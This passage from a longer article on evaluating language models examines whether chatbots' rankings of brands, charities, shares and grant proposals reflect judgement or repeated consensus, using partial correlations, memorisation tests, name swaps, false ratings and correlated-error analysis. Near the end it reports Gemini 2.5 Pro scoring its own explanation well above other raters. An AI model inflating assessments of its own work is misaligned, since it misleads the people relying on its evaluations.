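Models' answers about brands can also be checked against surveys of buyers. In *Determining the Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Perceptual Analysis*, Li, Castelo and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could replace the surveys used to make *perceptual maps*, which show marketers which brands people see as similar. They compared answers about 21 car brands from GPT-4 and the older GPT-Neo with people's answers, and reported over 75% agreement.

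The measure compares three brands at a time. If people see BMW as closer to Audi than to Ford, the model agrees when its answers also put Audi closer. Random answers would agree half the time. GPT-4's similarity ratings agreed with people's in about 82% of cases, or 87% after correcting for inconsistency within each set of answers. The 82% figure corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.63.

The researchers tested the 21 brands that GPT-Neo named most often, so the agreement may not extend to brands the model rarely mentioned, or to other markets. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) notes that the match was better for cars than for clothing and hotel brands. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) points out that Li and colleagues checked the car results against records of which cars people traded in for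 which others, as well as against surveys.

A marketer wants a perceptual map to match public perception, so if buyers wrongly think that a brand is unreliable, the map should show it as unreliable. That answer would be wrong for a shopper, who needs to know which car will break down. Li and colleagues also collected ratings of attributes such as reliability and safety. The raters had a median age of 23, and the brands included Ferrari and Lamborghini, so most of these ratings must reflect reputation rather than experience of owning the cars.

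Reputation and test results can differ because reputation mostly attaches to a brand, while a test score belongs to one product. Lexus is known for reliable cars, and a language model that repeated this would be right about many of them but wrong about the GX. Reputations also take time to change, whereas a manufacturer can redesign a car in a year. But Consumer Reports' reliability scores draw on owners' reports, which a brand's reputation may influence, so a language model that repeated that reputation could match these scores somewhat better than it would match laboratory test results.

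A researcher with both kinds of data can estimate how much reputation explains. Suppose a model's ranking of products correlates at 0.5 with test scores and at 0.6 with a survey of reputation, and the survey correlates at 0.7 with the test scores. The *partial correlation* between the model and the tests, which holds reputation constant, is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14

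Most of the model's apparent skill at picking good products could then come from picking products that people admire. Products with a strong reputation but poor test results, like the Lexus GX, and products with a weak reputation but good test results would best show whether its recommendations follow reputation or quality.

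## Testing whether the model judges or repeats

A researcher can tell sound judgement from absorbed consensus only by finding or creating cases where the two would produce different rankings. The easiest method requires only a third ranking of the same entities, with no new answers from the model.

### Holding prominence constant

The partial correlation from the brand example works for any third ranking. If M is the model ranking, E the expert ranking and P the ranking by prominence, then

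partial ρ = (ρ_ME − ρ_MP × ρ_EP) / √((1 − ρ_MP²) × (1 − ρ_EP²))

Suppose the eight charities A to H, on which the model and the experts agree at 0.62, have prominence ranks 1 to 8 in that order. The experts place four of them two places away from their prominence rank and the other four exactly on it, and so does the model. Prominence therefore correlates with each ranking at 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ 504 = 0.81. To three decimals, the partial correlation is

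(0.619 − 0.810 × 0.810) / (1 − 0.810²) = −0.037 / 0.344 = −0.11

The agreement between the model and the experts disappears when prominence is held constant. This could mean that the model ranked the charities by fame, but it could also happen if the model and the experts both judged quality and ignored fame. Suppose good charities become prominent because they are good, so that the order of prominence is also the true order of quality. If the experts and the model judge quality independently, make unrelated mistakes, and each correlate with the true order at 0.81, their rankings should correlate with each other at about 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66, close to the actual 0.62. Holding prominence constant would then leave no agreement. Evaluators' recommendations also make charities famous, which has the same effect.

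The adjustment can also remove too little if the measure of prominence is poor, as Wikipedia visits were for brands. Eight charities are far too few to estimate the partial correlation precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.70.

A partial correlation that stays high after controlling for fame is more informative than one that falls to zero, because it shows that fame alone doesn't explain the agreement. But the model could still have memorised the ratings of both obscure and famous charities.

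### Asking the model to recall the rating

A researcher can test whether a model has memorized a published rating by asking for it with web search off. Exact figures are the best evidence of memorization. A model that gives $5,500 as the Against Malaria Foundation's cost per life saved was probably trained on GiveWell's figure, but an answer of four stars for a charity may be a guess.

Language models can recall published figures very accurately. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on nearly 8,500 days before its training cutoff of October 2023. Its average error was 0.6%, compared with 17% for days after the cutoff. For month-end share prices from 2014 to 2023, its average error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. A model may likewise have memorised the ratings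 of famous charities but not those of obscure ones, so the researcher should test recall for every entity in the ranking.

A model's correct answers should be compared with a baseline, because some ratings are easy to guess. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gave models a date, asked about economic outcomes, and compared their answers with those of readers that could not have known the outcomes. These readers scored up to 0.64 on questions about economic growth, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, using only general impressions of dates and periods. Similarly, someone who has never seen Moody's rating of a large electricity company could guess it to within a notch or two. A fair baseline for credit ratings would be a guess based on the company's size and industry.

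A model that fails to recall a rating may still have learned it. In *Brand Recall and Category Accuracy in Language Models*, Moore (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, to name business software in 333 categories. It named only 51% of the 1,000 brands on Moore's list. But when Moore gave it a brand and five possible categories, it ranked the right category first 79% of the time. Some brand names reveal the category, but the model evidently had information about many brands it had not named.

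Conversely, a model may remember something without using it. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested whether models could predict how share prices would react to earnings announcements. Given only the ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna got the direction right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% for later ones. Yet no agent that also read news and other data did better than 54.5%. Hiding the company's name also made hardly any difference to GPT-5.6 Luna's trading profits.

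Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, present a test of whether memory affects a model's answers. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given date, and allowed the answer "unknown". The recall score is the total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Gao and colleagues then had the model predict returns from news headlines. When the recall score was one standard deviation higher, the link between prediction and return was about a third stronger.

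The same method would work for charities. If a model agrees with GiveWell mainly about the charities whose ratings it reports remembering, it is probably repeating some of those ratings. But those charities also have the most published evidence, so a model that judges well might do better on them too. Gao and colleagues report that the effect disappeared after the training cutoff, as it should if memory caused it. However, recall scores after the cutoff were close to zero on average, and having so little variation to test weakens this evidence.

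False memories of ratings may be the best evidence of whether a model judges or repeats. Suppose a model wrongly recalls that a charity with excellent evidence has two stars, and also ranks it near the bottom. Repeating the misremembered rating would explain that ranking, but sound judgement wouldn't. Such cases may be common, since *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false memories did more than missing ones to pull models' forecasts away from market prices. The researcher should still look for a source of the error, such as an outdated rating, because the model might have made up the two stars to match its low assessment of the charity.

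A model can rank items well without showing signs of recall. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026), models' predictions of chemical properties had rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.83 with laboratory measurements. In the data sets that passed a check for memorisation, the models reproduced the digits of the published values no more often than expected by chance. They seem to have learned something about the properties rather than memorised the table of results.

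### Ratings newer than the training cutoff

A model can't have learned in training any ratings that evaluators issued after its cutoff, so one test is whether it agrees with those ratings as well as it does with earlier ones. However, a new rating usually repeats the old one, so the test should concentrate on ratings that changed. For example, GiveWell's lookbacks on New Incentives and vitamin A supplements reversed the order of the two programmes. A researcher could take a model whose cutoff came before the lookbacks, give it the new figures on costs and coverage but not GiveWell's conclusion, and see whether it also reverses the order. The model needs the new figures because even an excellent judge would have no reason to reverse the order without them.

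Results before and after the cutoff can differ a lot. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's "forecasts" of US inflation in past periods compared well with standard methods, but most of the forecasts collected in real time were inaccurate and out of date. Memory doesn't inflate every result, though. Wu and colleagues extended their test of credit downgrades back to the year before the cutoff, using companies that appeared in both periods. The model's scores predicted downgrades no better in the earlier period, even though the model could have seen some of the outcomes in training.

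A researcher can't get around the cutoff by telling the model to ignore later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked about US economic growth in later quarters. When the instruction appeared only in the background prompt, the model was still right 98% of the time about whether growth had exceeded 2.5%. When the question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters. Those refusals don't show that it had lost access to the figures, since it may only have been imitating a model from 2010.

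Researchers could also use models whose training text actually stops earlier. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on text up to a particular year. A researcher could compare a model whose text ends the year before a rating appeared with one whose text ends the year after. If the later model agrees with the evaluator much more, it has probably learned the rating, or the discussion of it, from its training text. But training so many models is expensive, and these are much weaker than the chatbots donors use, so the result may not apply to those chatbots.

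Memorised outcomes can also distort comparisons between models. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, ranked 11 models on financial tests from before and after their cutoffs, and the two rankings correlated at 0.78. A method that reduces the effect of memorised outcomes raised the correlation to 0.85, though a rise this small could be chance with only 11 models.

If agreement drops after the training cutoff, the cause is unclear, because the model lacks the recent evidence as well as the recent ratings. Agreement that persists is better evidence of judgement, but only if enough ratings have changed, and a dozen downgrades are too few to rule out luck. The changes also have to be hard to foresee. The press often reports that a company is in trouble months before an agency downgrades it, so the model may have seen those reports in training.

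### Hiding the name

Another approach is to give the model the evidence about each charity under a label such as "Charity 1" instead of its name. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) proposed this for companies in news stories. It distinguishes *look-ahead bias*, where the model draws on training data about what happened after the story, from the *distraction effect*, where the model's general knowledge of the company affects how it interprets the story, for better or worse. Only look-ahead bias should disappear for stories published after the training cutoff.

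If a model matches the experts nearly as well without names, it can evidently judge from the evidence supplied. A large drop in agreement is harder to interpret, because hiding names also removes information, as Wu and colleagues found with credit downgrades. To see what the model did differently without names, they had it score ten credit risks for each company and quote the passage behind each score. About 41% of the lost accuracy arose because the model picked different passages or missed a risk, and the other 59% because it gave the same passage a different score. Those changed scores don't show that the model was repeating known ratings, since an analyst using judgement would also read the same passage differently if they knew the company.

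Hiding a name may also fail to hide the entity. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of earnings calls with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It still identified the company in 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones, and in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from one masked transcript. Wu and colleagues' more thorough masking hid most companies, but they tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model.

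Charities would be difficult to disguise. Few organisations hand out malaria nets on a huge scale, and leaving out the nets would remove most of the evidence the model needs to judge the charity. The researcher can ask the model to guess each name after it has finished ranking, and report the results separately for the charities it failed to identify. Hiding only the dates is even less reliable. In *MemTrial* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini chose investments without seeing any dates. Its monthly return was 0.13 percentage points above that of an equal split of the money before its training cutoff and 0.10 points below it afterwards, though the markets also differed between the two periods.

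The best test hides names and compares results from before and after the training cutoff, as Wang did. Five models made trades before 598 earnings announcements by large US companies, once with the company's name and once without. For announcements before its cutoff, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 0.33% per announcement with names and 0.01% without them. After the cutoff, it lost 0.26% per announcement with names and did worse than it did without them. The earlier advantage therefore probably came from remembering outcomes.

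Wang also had models decide whether to buy shares that had just fallen on bad news. The models chose better when they saw company names in six of eight comparisons, though only one of the differences was larger than chance would explain. For agents that worked in several steps, the advantage didn't shrink after the cutoff. This suggests that names sometimes help because the model has useful background knowledge about the company.

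### Swapping names and changing facts

A researcher can also keep the record the same and change only the name on it. If a model judges only the record, the name should make no difference. In the most thorough test of this kind, *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products. Each list had one real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented ones that the models did not recognise.

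When all ten products had the same star rating, price, number of reviews and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had clearly better data in a direct comparison, they chose the real brand only 2% to 5% of the time. Chu and Hou then varied the size of the invented brand's advantage, and estimated that the models would choose it half the time if its rating was 0.075 of a star higher or its price about 7% lower. Claude was the least likely to switch, choosing the invented brand 22% of the time at the smallest rating advantage tested, compared with 83% for Gemini and 92% for GPT-4o-mini. The pattern was similar for USB cables and batteries.

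Over 14,395 trials, the product data explained 82.4% of the variation in ranking, position in the list 6.5%, and brand name 1.2%. The name mattered most for products of middling quality. Good products ranked high and bad ones low whatever their names, so the models seem to have used the name mainly to break ties.

These percentages depend on the design of the experiment. Chu and Hou made some products much better than others, and if the products had been more alike, the brand's share would have been larger. In real shops, competing products often have ratings within a tenth of a star of each other, so the name might determine many recommendations. The models' preference for the real brand in a tie is also defensible, since a shopper may sensibly prefer a company with a history to an unknown one.

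The product data also included star ratings and review counts, which reflect other customers' opinions. A model that follows them is still repeating a consensus, but one from the prompt rather than from training. To test whether the model can judge the products themselves, a researcher would have to supply ingredients and laboratory results without the ratings or review counts.

Changing one decisive fact, such as a charity's cost per treatment, tests whether the model uses the evidence at all. If the change is large enough to alter the correct order but the charity's rank stays the same, the model is probably ranking it by reputation. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as the street address, shows how much the ranking moves when nothing relevant has changed.

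A model can respond to evidence without judging whether it is good. Chu and Hou gave an invented skincare brand the same data as the real one and added a made-up claim of clinical proof. The invented brand won 73% of the time with the claim, compared with about 4% without it. On average, the claim helped as much as an extra 0.17 of a star in the brand's rating. With a warning of limited stock instead, the brand won only 12% of the time. Claude responded to moderate clinical claims in 55% of cases but to aggressive ones in only 9%, perhaps because the aggressive claims looked implausible. When all nine invented brands made clinical claims, the real brand again won 94% of the time.

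Swapping names can raise some scores and lower others, so the effects can cancel out on average. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three leading models score identical documents under different file names. The size and direction of the change in score depended on both the document and the label. A researcher who swaps the names of 40 charities should therefore report how far each one moved as well as the average.

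A simpler version compares the model's answers with and without the name. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) had models rate sentences about company results both ways, on a scale from 1 to 5, and called the difference the company-specific bias. The difference measures how much the name changes the rating, but "bias" may be too strong a word for it, because part of it could come from accurate knowledge of the company.

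### Supplying a false rating

A false rating makes the opinion in a report conflict with the evidence, which helps show which of the two a model follows. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) used 8,868 reports by investment analysts, each about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) long. The first sentence of each report gave the analyst's rating of the company's shares as bullish, neutral or bearish. Models read each report in several versions: with the rating, without it, with a false one in its place, and with all strongly opinionated sentences removed. They then had to give their own rating.

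Hu and Zhao also used the shares' later performance to work out what the right ratings would have been. By this standard, 30% of the shares deserved a bullish rating, 40% a neutral one and 30% a bearish one. The table shows the results for six of the 19 models, in percent.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with analyst, rating shown | 95 | 96 | 91 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
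| Agrees with analyst, rating removed | 87 | 90 | 80 | 84 | 88 | 79 |
| Follows a false rating | 34 | 49 | 36 | 37 | 11 | 60 |
| Right about returns, rating shown | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Right about returns, rating removed | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 27 | 34 |
| Right about returns, opinions removed | 34 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 33 | 36 |

The models followed false ratings in 11% to 60% of cases. Hu and Zhao give an average of about 30% in their text, but the figures for the 19 models average 38%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Some of the matches must be coincidence, because a model that ignored the false rating might have disagreed with the analyst anyway. GPT-5 matched the false rating 34% of the time. Without any rating, it disagreed with the analyst 13% of the time, and only some of those answers would match a randomly chosen false rating, so most of the 34% reflects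 the false rating's influence.

Removing the true rating from each report reduced agreement with the analysts by 6 to 21 percentage points. Agreement usually stayed high, but this isn't strong evidence that the models judged the shares independently. The analysts rated 72% of the shares bullish, so a model that always said "bullish" would have agreed with them 72% of the time. The rest of each report also contained the analyst's arguments, which could have led a model to the same rating.

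Following the analysts did not help the models predict returns. The analysts were right 33% of the time, the rate expected if their ratings were unrelated to returns, given how often each rating occurred. Without the rating, the large commercial models improved by about one point or less, while several small ones fell to about 27%. That is surprisingly low, because even ratings unrelated to returns should be right at least 30% of the time. Unusable answers may have contributed, though Hu and Zhao don't say so.

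Removing all strongly opinionated sentences raised most models' accuracy, to between 33% and 38%. Hu and Zhao point out that some models then beat the analysts, but always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time, more often than any model. The experiment therefore shows clearly that models follow opinions in a document, but gives little evidence that they judge shares well without those opinions.

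*Fin-Bias* concerns opinions in the prompt, and a model might treat opinions from training differently. Giving the model a false rating can also produce misleadingly good results if the entity is famous. If a researcher says that GiveWell rates the Against Malaria Foundation poorly and the model disagrees, the model may have weighed the evidence or remembered the real rating. The test works better with hidden names or little-known entities.

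### Turning web search off

If a model's agreement with Consumer Reports rises sharply when it can search, it has probably found the scores or articles about them. If agreement falls, it may be finding poor or outdated pages, like the one that led to Gemini's wrong score for the Lexus GX.

If turning on search doesn't change the ranking, the model may still be repeating ratings from training, or it may be searching without using the results, since chatbots sometimes choose brands before any results arrive. A stricter test is to allow searches but block the evaluator's website and any page that quotes its ratings, so the model can still find accounts, trials and repair records. The model would still see some ratings, because news articles often repeat them without naming the source.

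### Entities that nobody has rated

The strongest test is to have the model rank entities that no evaluator has rated, so that it has no published rating to repeat, and then have experts rate the same entities. A researcher could draw 40 health charities at random from a public register, record the model's ranking, and ask experts to estimate the charities' cost-effectiveness without showing them the ranking. This resembles the second stage of the check that Rethink Priorities proposed for Charity Navigator, and would be similarly expensive.

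High agreement would be good evidence that the model can extend its judgement to new charities, provided it also beats rankings by size and prominence. Low agreement could mean poor judgement, or just that almost nobody has written about these charities. Giving the model the same documents as the experts would help distinguish the two.

The model and the experts can still make the same mistakes. For example, both may overrate a charity because its annual report is well written. The experts may also use a language model to summarise the documents, in which case their ratings are no longer independent of it. Similar charities also often get similar ratings, so a model that has learned from GiveWell's recommendations of malaria nets could correctly place an unrated net charity near the top without assessing it. The sample should therefore include good and bad charities doing the same kind of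 work.

An easier test is to record a model's ranking of the charities that Animal Charity Evaluators is about to review, then compare it with the results. However, some of these charities will have earlier reviews that the model could repeat, and charities selected for review may not differ much in quality.

### Is relying on experts good judgement?

All these tests treat repetition as a failing, even though an expert's rating is evidence, and often the best available. People rely on experts all the time, and a model that ignored their ratings would lose useful information. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) similarly argues that memorisation is "not intrinsically bad".

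The same paper explains when memorisation becomes a problem, using the example of a student preparing for a game theory exam. A student who has memorised the answers to particular games instead of learning the method won't be able to solve a game when the payoffs change. A model that has memorised charity ratings has the same problem when a programme's costs double or a new charity appears.

A chatbot that repeats expert ratings also adds no new information. A donor who consults GiveWell and then the chatbot may feel reassured that two sources agree, when the chatbot has only repeated GiveWell's opinion, including any mistakes. Deferring to experts may suit a donor, but it is useless to an evaluator who wants a second opinion.

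Human experts defer to one another too, but good ones are selective about whom they trust. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) describes a model that saw the same figures for a company twice, once with an endorsement from a top analyst at JP Morgan and once with an endorsement from an amateur investor's blog. Its advice changed from "buy" to "hold". The paper counts this as bias because the figures were identical, but the source of an opinion can be relevant. An investor who knew that the analyst was usually right and the blogger usually wrong would have good reason to treat them differently. Job titles are a poor substitute for a track record, however. The analysts in *Fin-Bias* were professionals, and their ratings were no better than chance. A researcher could test for selective trust by telling the model how often each rater had been right and checking whether it gives more weight to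 the more accurate one.

A good judge should also notice when a trusted expert has made a mistake. In GiveWell's calculation for Nigeria, 22% of the children would have slept under a net anyway. Suppose a researcher changes this to 82% and leaves the conclusion unchanged. With the new figure, $1 million would avert about 40 deaths instead of 170. A model that still endorses the original conclusion is relying on GiveWell's name, while one that points out the contradiction and lowers its estimate is checking the work, though it may have learned a great deal from GiveWell.

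## Agreement among models and agreement with experts

A donor who doubts one chatbot's recommendation may put the same question to two more. When all three name the Against Malaria Foundation, their agreement strengthens the case for it only if the models could have made different mistakes. Models trained on much of the same text may share the same errors.

Language models are often in the position of those newspaper readers, because developers train them on much of the same public web text, so a mistake that is common on the web can reach all of them. Developers also use similar designs and training methods, such as rewarding answers that people like, and they sometimes build one model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared two Llama models from Meta, one of which seems to be an extension of the other's line that also handles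 images. When both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company has publicly described a connection. A researcher therefore can't always tell from the names which models are related.

### Three correlations to compare

Four models gave ten Japanese companies similar ESG scores, but without an outside rating, their agreement is little evidence that the scores are accurate. A researcher needs to know how closely the models agree with each other and with experts, and how closely the experts agree among themselves. A correlation of 0.5 between models and experts would be respectable for ESG ratings but poor for credit ratings, because experts agree less with each other about ESG.

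| Model with model | Model with expert | Expert with expert | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Models and experts rank by much the same thing, through judgement or absorbed consensus |
| High | Low | High | The models share something that the experts don't, such as a preference for famous names |
| High | Low | Low | The expert ratings are too inconsistent to judge the models by |
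| Low | Low | High | The models' rankings are mostly noise, or each model interprets the question differently |

Spearman's correction for unreliable rankings makes these patterns more precise. Suppose the models have nothing in common with each other except what they also have in common with the experts. The corrected correlation between models and experts would then be 1, which means that

expected model-with-model correlation = (model-with-expert correlation)² / (expert-with-expert correlation)

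For example, if models correlate with experts at 0.6 and experts with each other at 0.8, the models should correlate with each other at 0.36 ÷ 0.8 = 0.45. If they correlate at 0.9 instead, about half of their agreement comes from something the experts don't share. It could be a mistake the models share, or a sound consideration the experts overlook.

### Two studies of grant proposals

Two studies from 2026 report both how well experts agree with each other and how well models agree with experts. The studies cover ratings of research proposals rather than organisations, but comparisons involving charities and companies seldom include both figures.

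*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The applications are well known because Wennerås and Wold showed in 1997 that women had to be much more productive than men to get the same scores. Six medium-sized open models scored each application five times on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence.

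*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 applications to four UK funding calls from 2023, in social science, engineering and physical science. Outside reviewers had scored each application, and members of a funding panel had then scored those that did well. The UK figures below are for Gemma 3 27B, the best of the six models tested, with its scores averaged over ten prompts.

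| | Swedish fellowships | UK reviewers | UK panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with model | 0.34 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Model with expert | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Expert with expert | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The formula above predicts a correlation of only 0.22² ÷ 0.62 = 0.08 between the models in the Swedish study. The actual correlation was 0.34, so most of their agreement seems unrelated to what the experts valued. The 0.62 correlation between expert panels is uncertain (95% interval 0.32 to 0.81) because only 26 applications had scores from two panels. But even a value of 0.32 would raise the predicted correlation between models to only 0.15.

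The models might have favoured certain topics or styles of writing. They did about as well with the title and summary as with the full text, and Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores guesses based on patterns. The models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed personal information, while the panels knew who the applicants were. Part of the gap may even count in the models' favour, because the expert scores contained the bias that Wennerås and Wold found, and a model that isn't given the applicant's name is less likely to reproduce it.

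In the UK study, the model came close to the standard of a single reviewer (0.19 against 0.24), but that standard is low. When Gemma scored one of two applications higher, the reviewers' average verdict favored the same one only 57% to 61% of the time. The panel members agreed with each other much more than with the model, but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, so some of their agreement came from reading the same reviews. Human experts, like models, can fail to be independent because they have read the same material.

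In the UK study, Gemma agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with each other. Its correlation with the average of the reviewers was 0.26, higher than the 0.24 between individual reviewers, but these figures aren't a fair comparison because an average is easier to match than a single score.

### Shared mistakes

Two models can agree because both are right. To separate this from shared error, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. One of their data sets had 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two models that each picked at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. In a larger set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

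Models from the same company shared more wrong answers in both data sets. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using the best model from each developer may therefore provide less variety than it seems. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer count as sharing a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Weak models may also guess more, which would scatter their wrong answers.

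Kim and colleagues simulated one consequence with job applications. Up to 20 employers ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 employers ranking at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure error alone. But charities could face a similar problem. If one chatbot leaves out a good charity, others may too, so a donor who consults several might still not hear of it.

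Forecasting offers a different kind of test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

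That measure exaggerates how far the models share mistakes, because any event that nobody could have foreseen pushes all three models' errors in the same direction. For example, if two people each say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be +0.5 on every tail and −0.5 on every head. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither person has misjudged anything. Still, the models did share real mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, and even the best of them was much less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users.

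### The effective number of votes

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, three models count as three votes. With a correlation of 1, they count as one. At Spiro's figure of 0.77, they count as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 / 2.54 ≈ 1.2

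Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because together they can never count as more than 1/ρ independent votes, which is 1.3 here. Thirteen models would count as 1.27 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each pair was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so five models counted as 2.0 votes and all nine as 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the count above about 2.6.

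The accuracy of the majority vote is a better check, since it doesn't depend on the formula. Kohli calculated that nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached the right answer by majority about 94% of the time. The actual majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. In two similar tests, the best single model beat the majority by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

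The task is an imperfect measure of error because people disagreed about many of the sentences. When all nine models differ from the majority, their reading may still be reasonable. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as four to six, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

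For charities, a researcher could define each model's error as the difference between its rank for a charity and the experts' rank, then correlate these errors between models. As with surprising events, if the experts have misjudged a charity and every model has judged it correctly, the models will all seem to make the same error, and the estimate of the effective number of votes will be too low.

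### Consensus on shares and merchant risk

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case of agreement. From February to November 2026, a trading system collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology. When all three models gave a "buy" or "sell" for the same share on the same day, they all said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Their errors correlated at 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority correctly predicted the direction of a share's price over the next month 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent models with the same individual accuracy.

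Most of that correlation follows from how rarely the models said "sell". Two models that always said "buy" would be wrong on the same days, whatever their reasons. The analysis also leaves out "hold" answers, so a day with two buys and a hold doesn't count as a disagreement. Only 177 cases had a known outcome, and many of them covered overlapping periods. The unanimous recommendations did beat a simple baseline. In calm markets they were right 61.9% of the time, while the shares in the sample rose in 53.2% of cases. But three buys were not strong confirmation, because the models agreed on "buy" almost regardless of the company.

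*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, the merchant-risk study described earlier, directly compares a consensus of models with a consensus of experts. Five models each wrote an explanation of what makes types of merchant more or less risky. The models and 26 payments-industry specialists then scored all five explanations out of 10. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher on average. A uniform difference like that wouldn't affect a ranking, and the models and experts ranked the explanations in largely the same order.

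The models differed more in how they scored their own work. GPT-5.1 scored its own explanation 0.33 points lower than the other models did, but within 0.01 of the experts' average. A researcher who treated the models' consensus as the truth would have considered GPT-5.1's score too low and raised it, moving it away from the experts' average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 0.77 points above the other models' average and 1.14 above the experts'.

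Each of these comparisons uses one explanation per model, so they can't show that the outlier is usually right. The experts ranked GPT-5.1's explanation second, but its risk levels came fourth when the researchers compared them with transaction data. The transaction sample was small enough that this difference could be chance, but a clear and persuasive explanation can also contain inaccurate ratings, so the experts' ranking isn't final either.

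### What averaging can and can't remove

Averaging several models reduces random error but leaves the error they share. With three equally accurate models, averaging reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for averaging several models' scores. Seven inexpensive models from seven developers scored 1,946 earnings calls by large US companies on 13 measures, using the same instructions. The models' rankings of the calls had an average correlation of 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for how positive a call sounded to 0.32 for how much integrity it conveyed. Averaging all seven models' scores gave rankings with a reliability of at least 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, but the levels of the scores reached that standard on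 only five.

Reliability here measures how much the models agree, not how accurate they are. The calculation treats everything the models have in common as signal, so a mistake that all seven make raises the reliability of their average. For example, if the models all favoured famous charities, their average would be a very reliable ranking by fame.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested newer models from OpenAI and Google on 250 of the calls, and found that agreement can rise with or without an improvement in accuracy. The models estimated the share of words that give specific details, such as names, dates and amounts. The correlation between the two companies' models on this measure rose from 0.37 to 0.61 with their successors from September 2026. Both also moved closer to a direct count of such words, so they had become more accurate. On how clearly managers answered questions, agreement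 rose from 0.68 to 0.73, but neither model moved closer to an established measure of evasive language. That measure is only a rough guide to clarity, so this result doesn't show whether the newer models judged clarity better.

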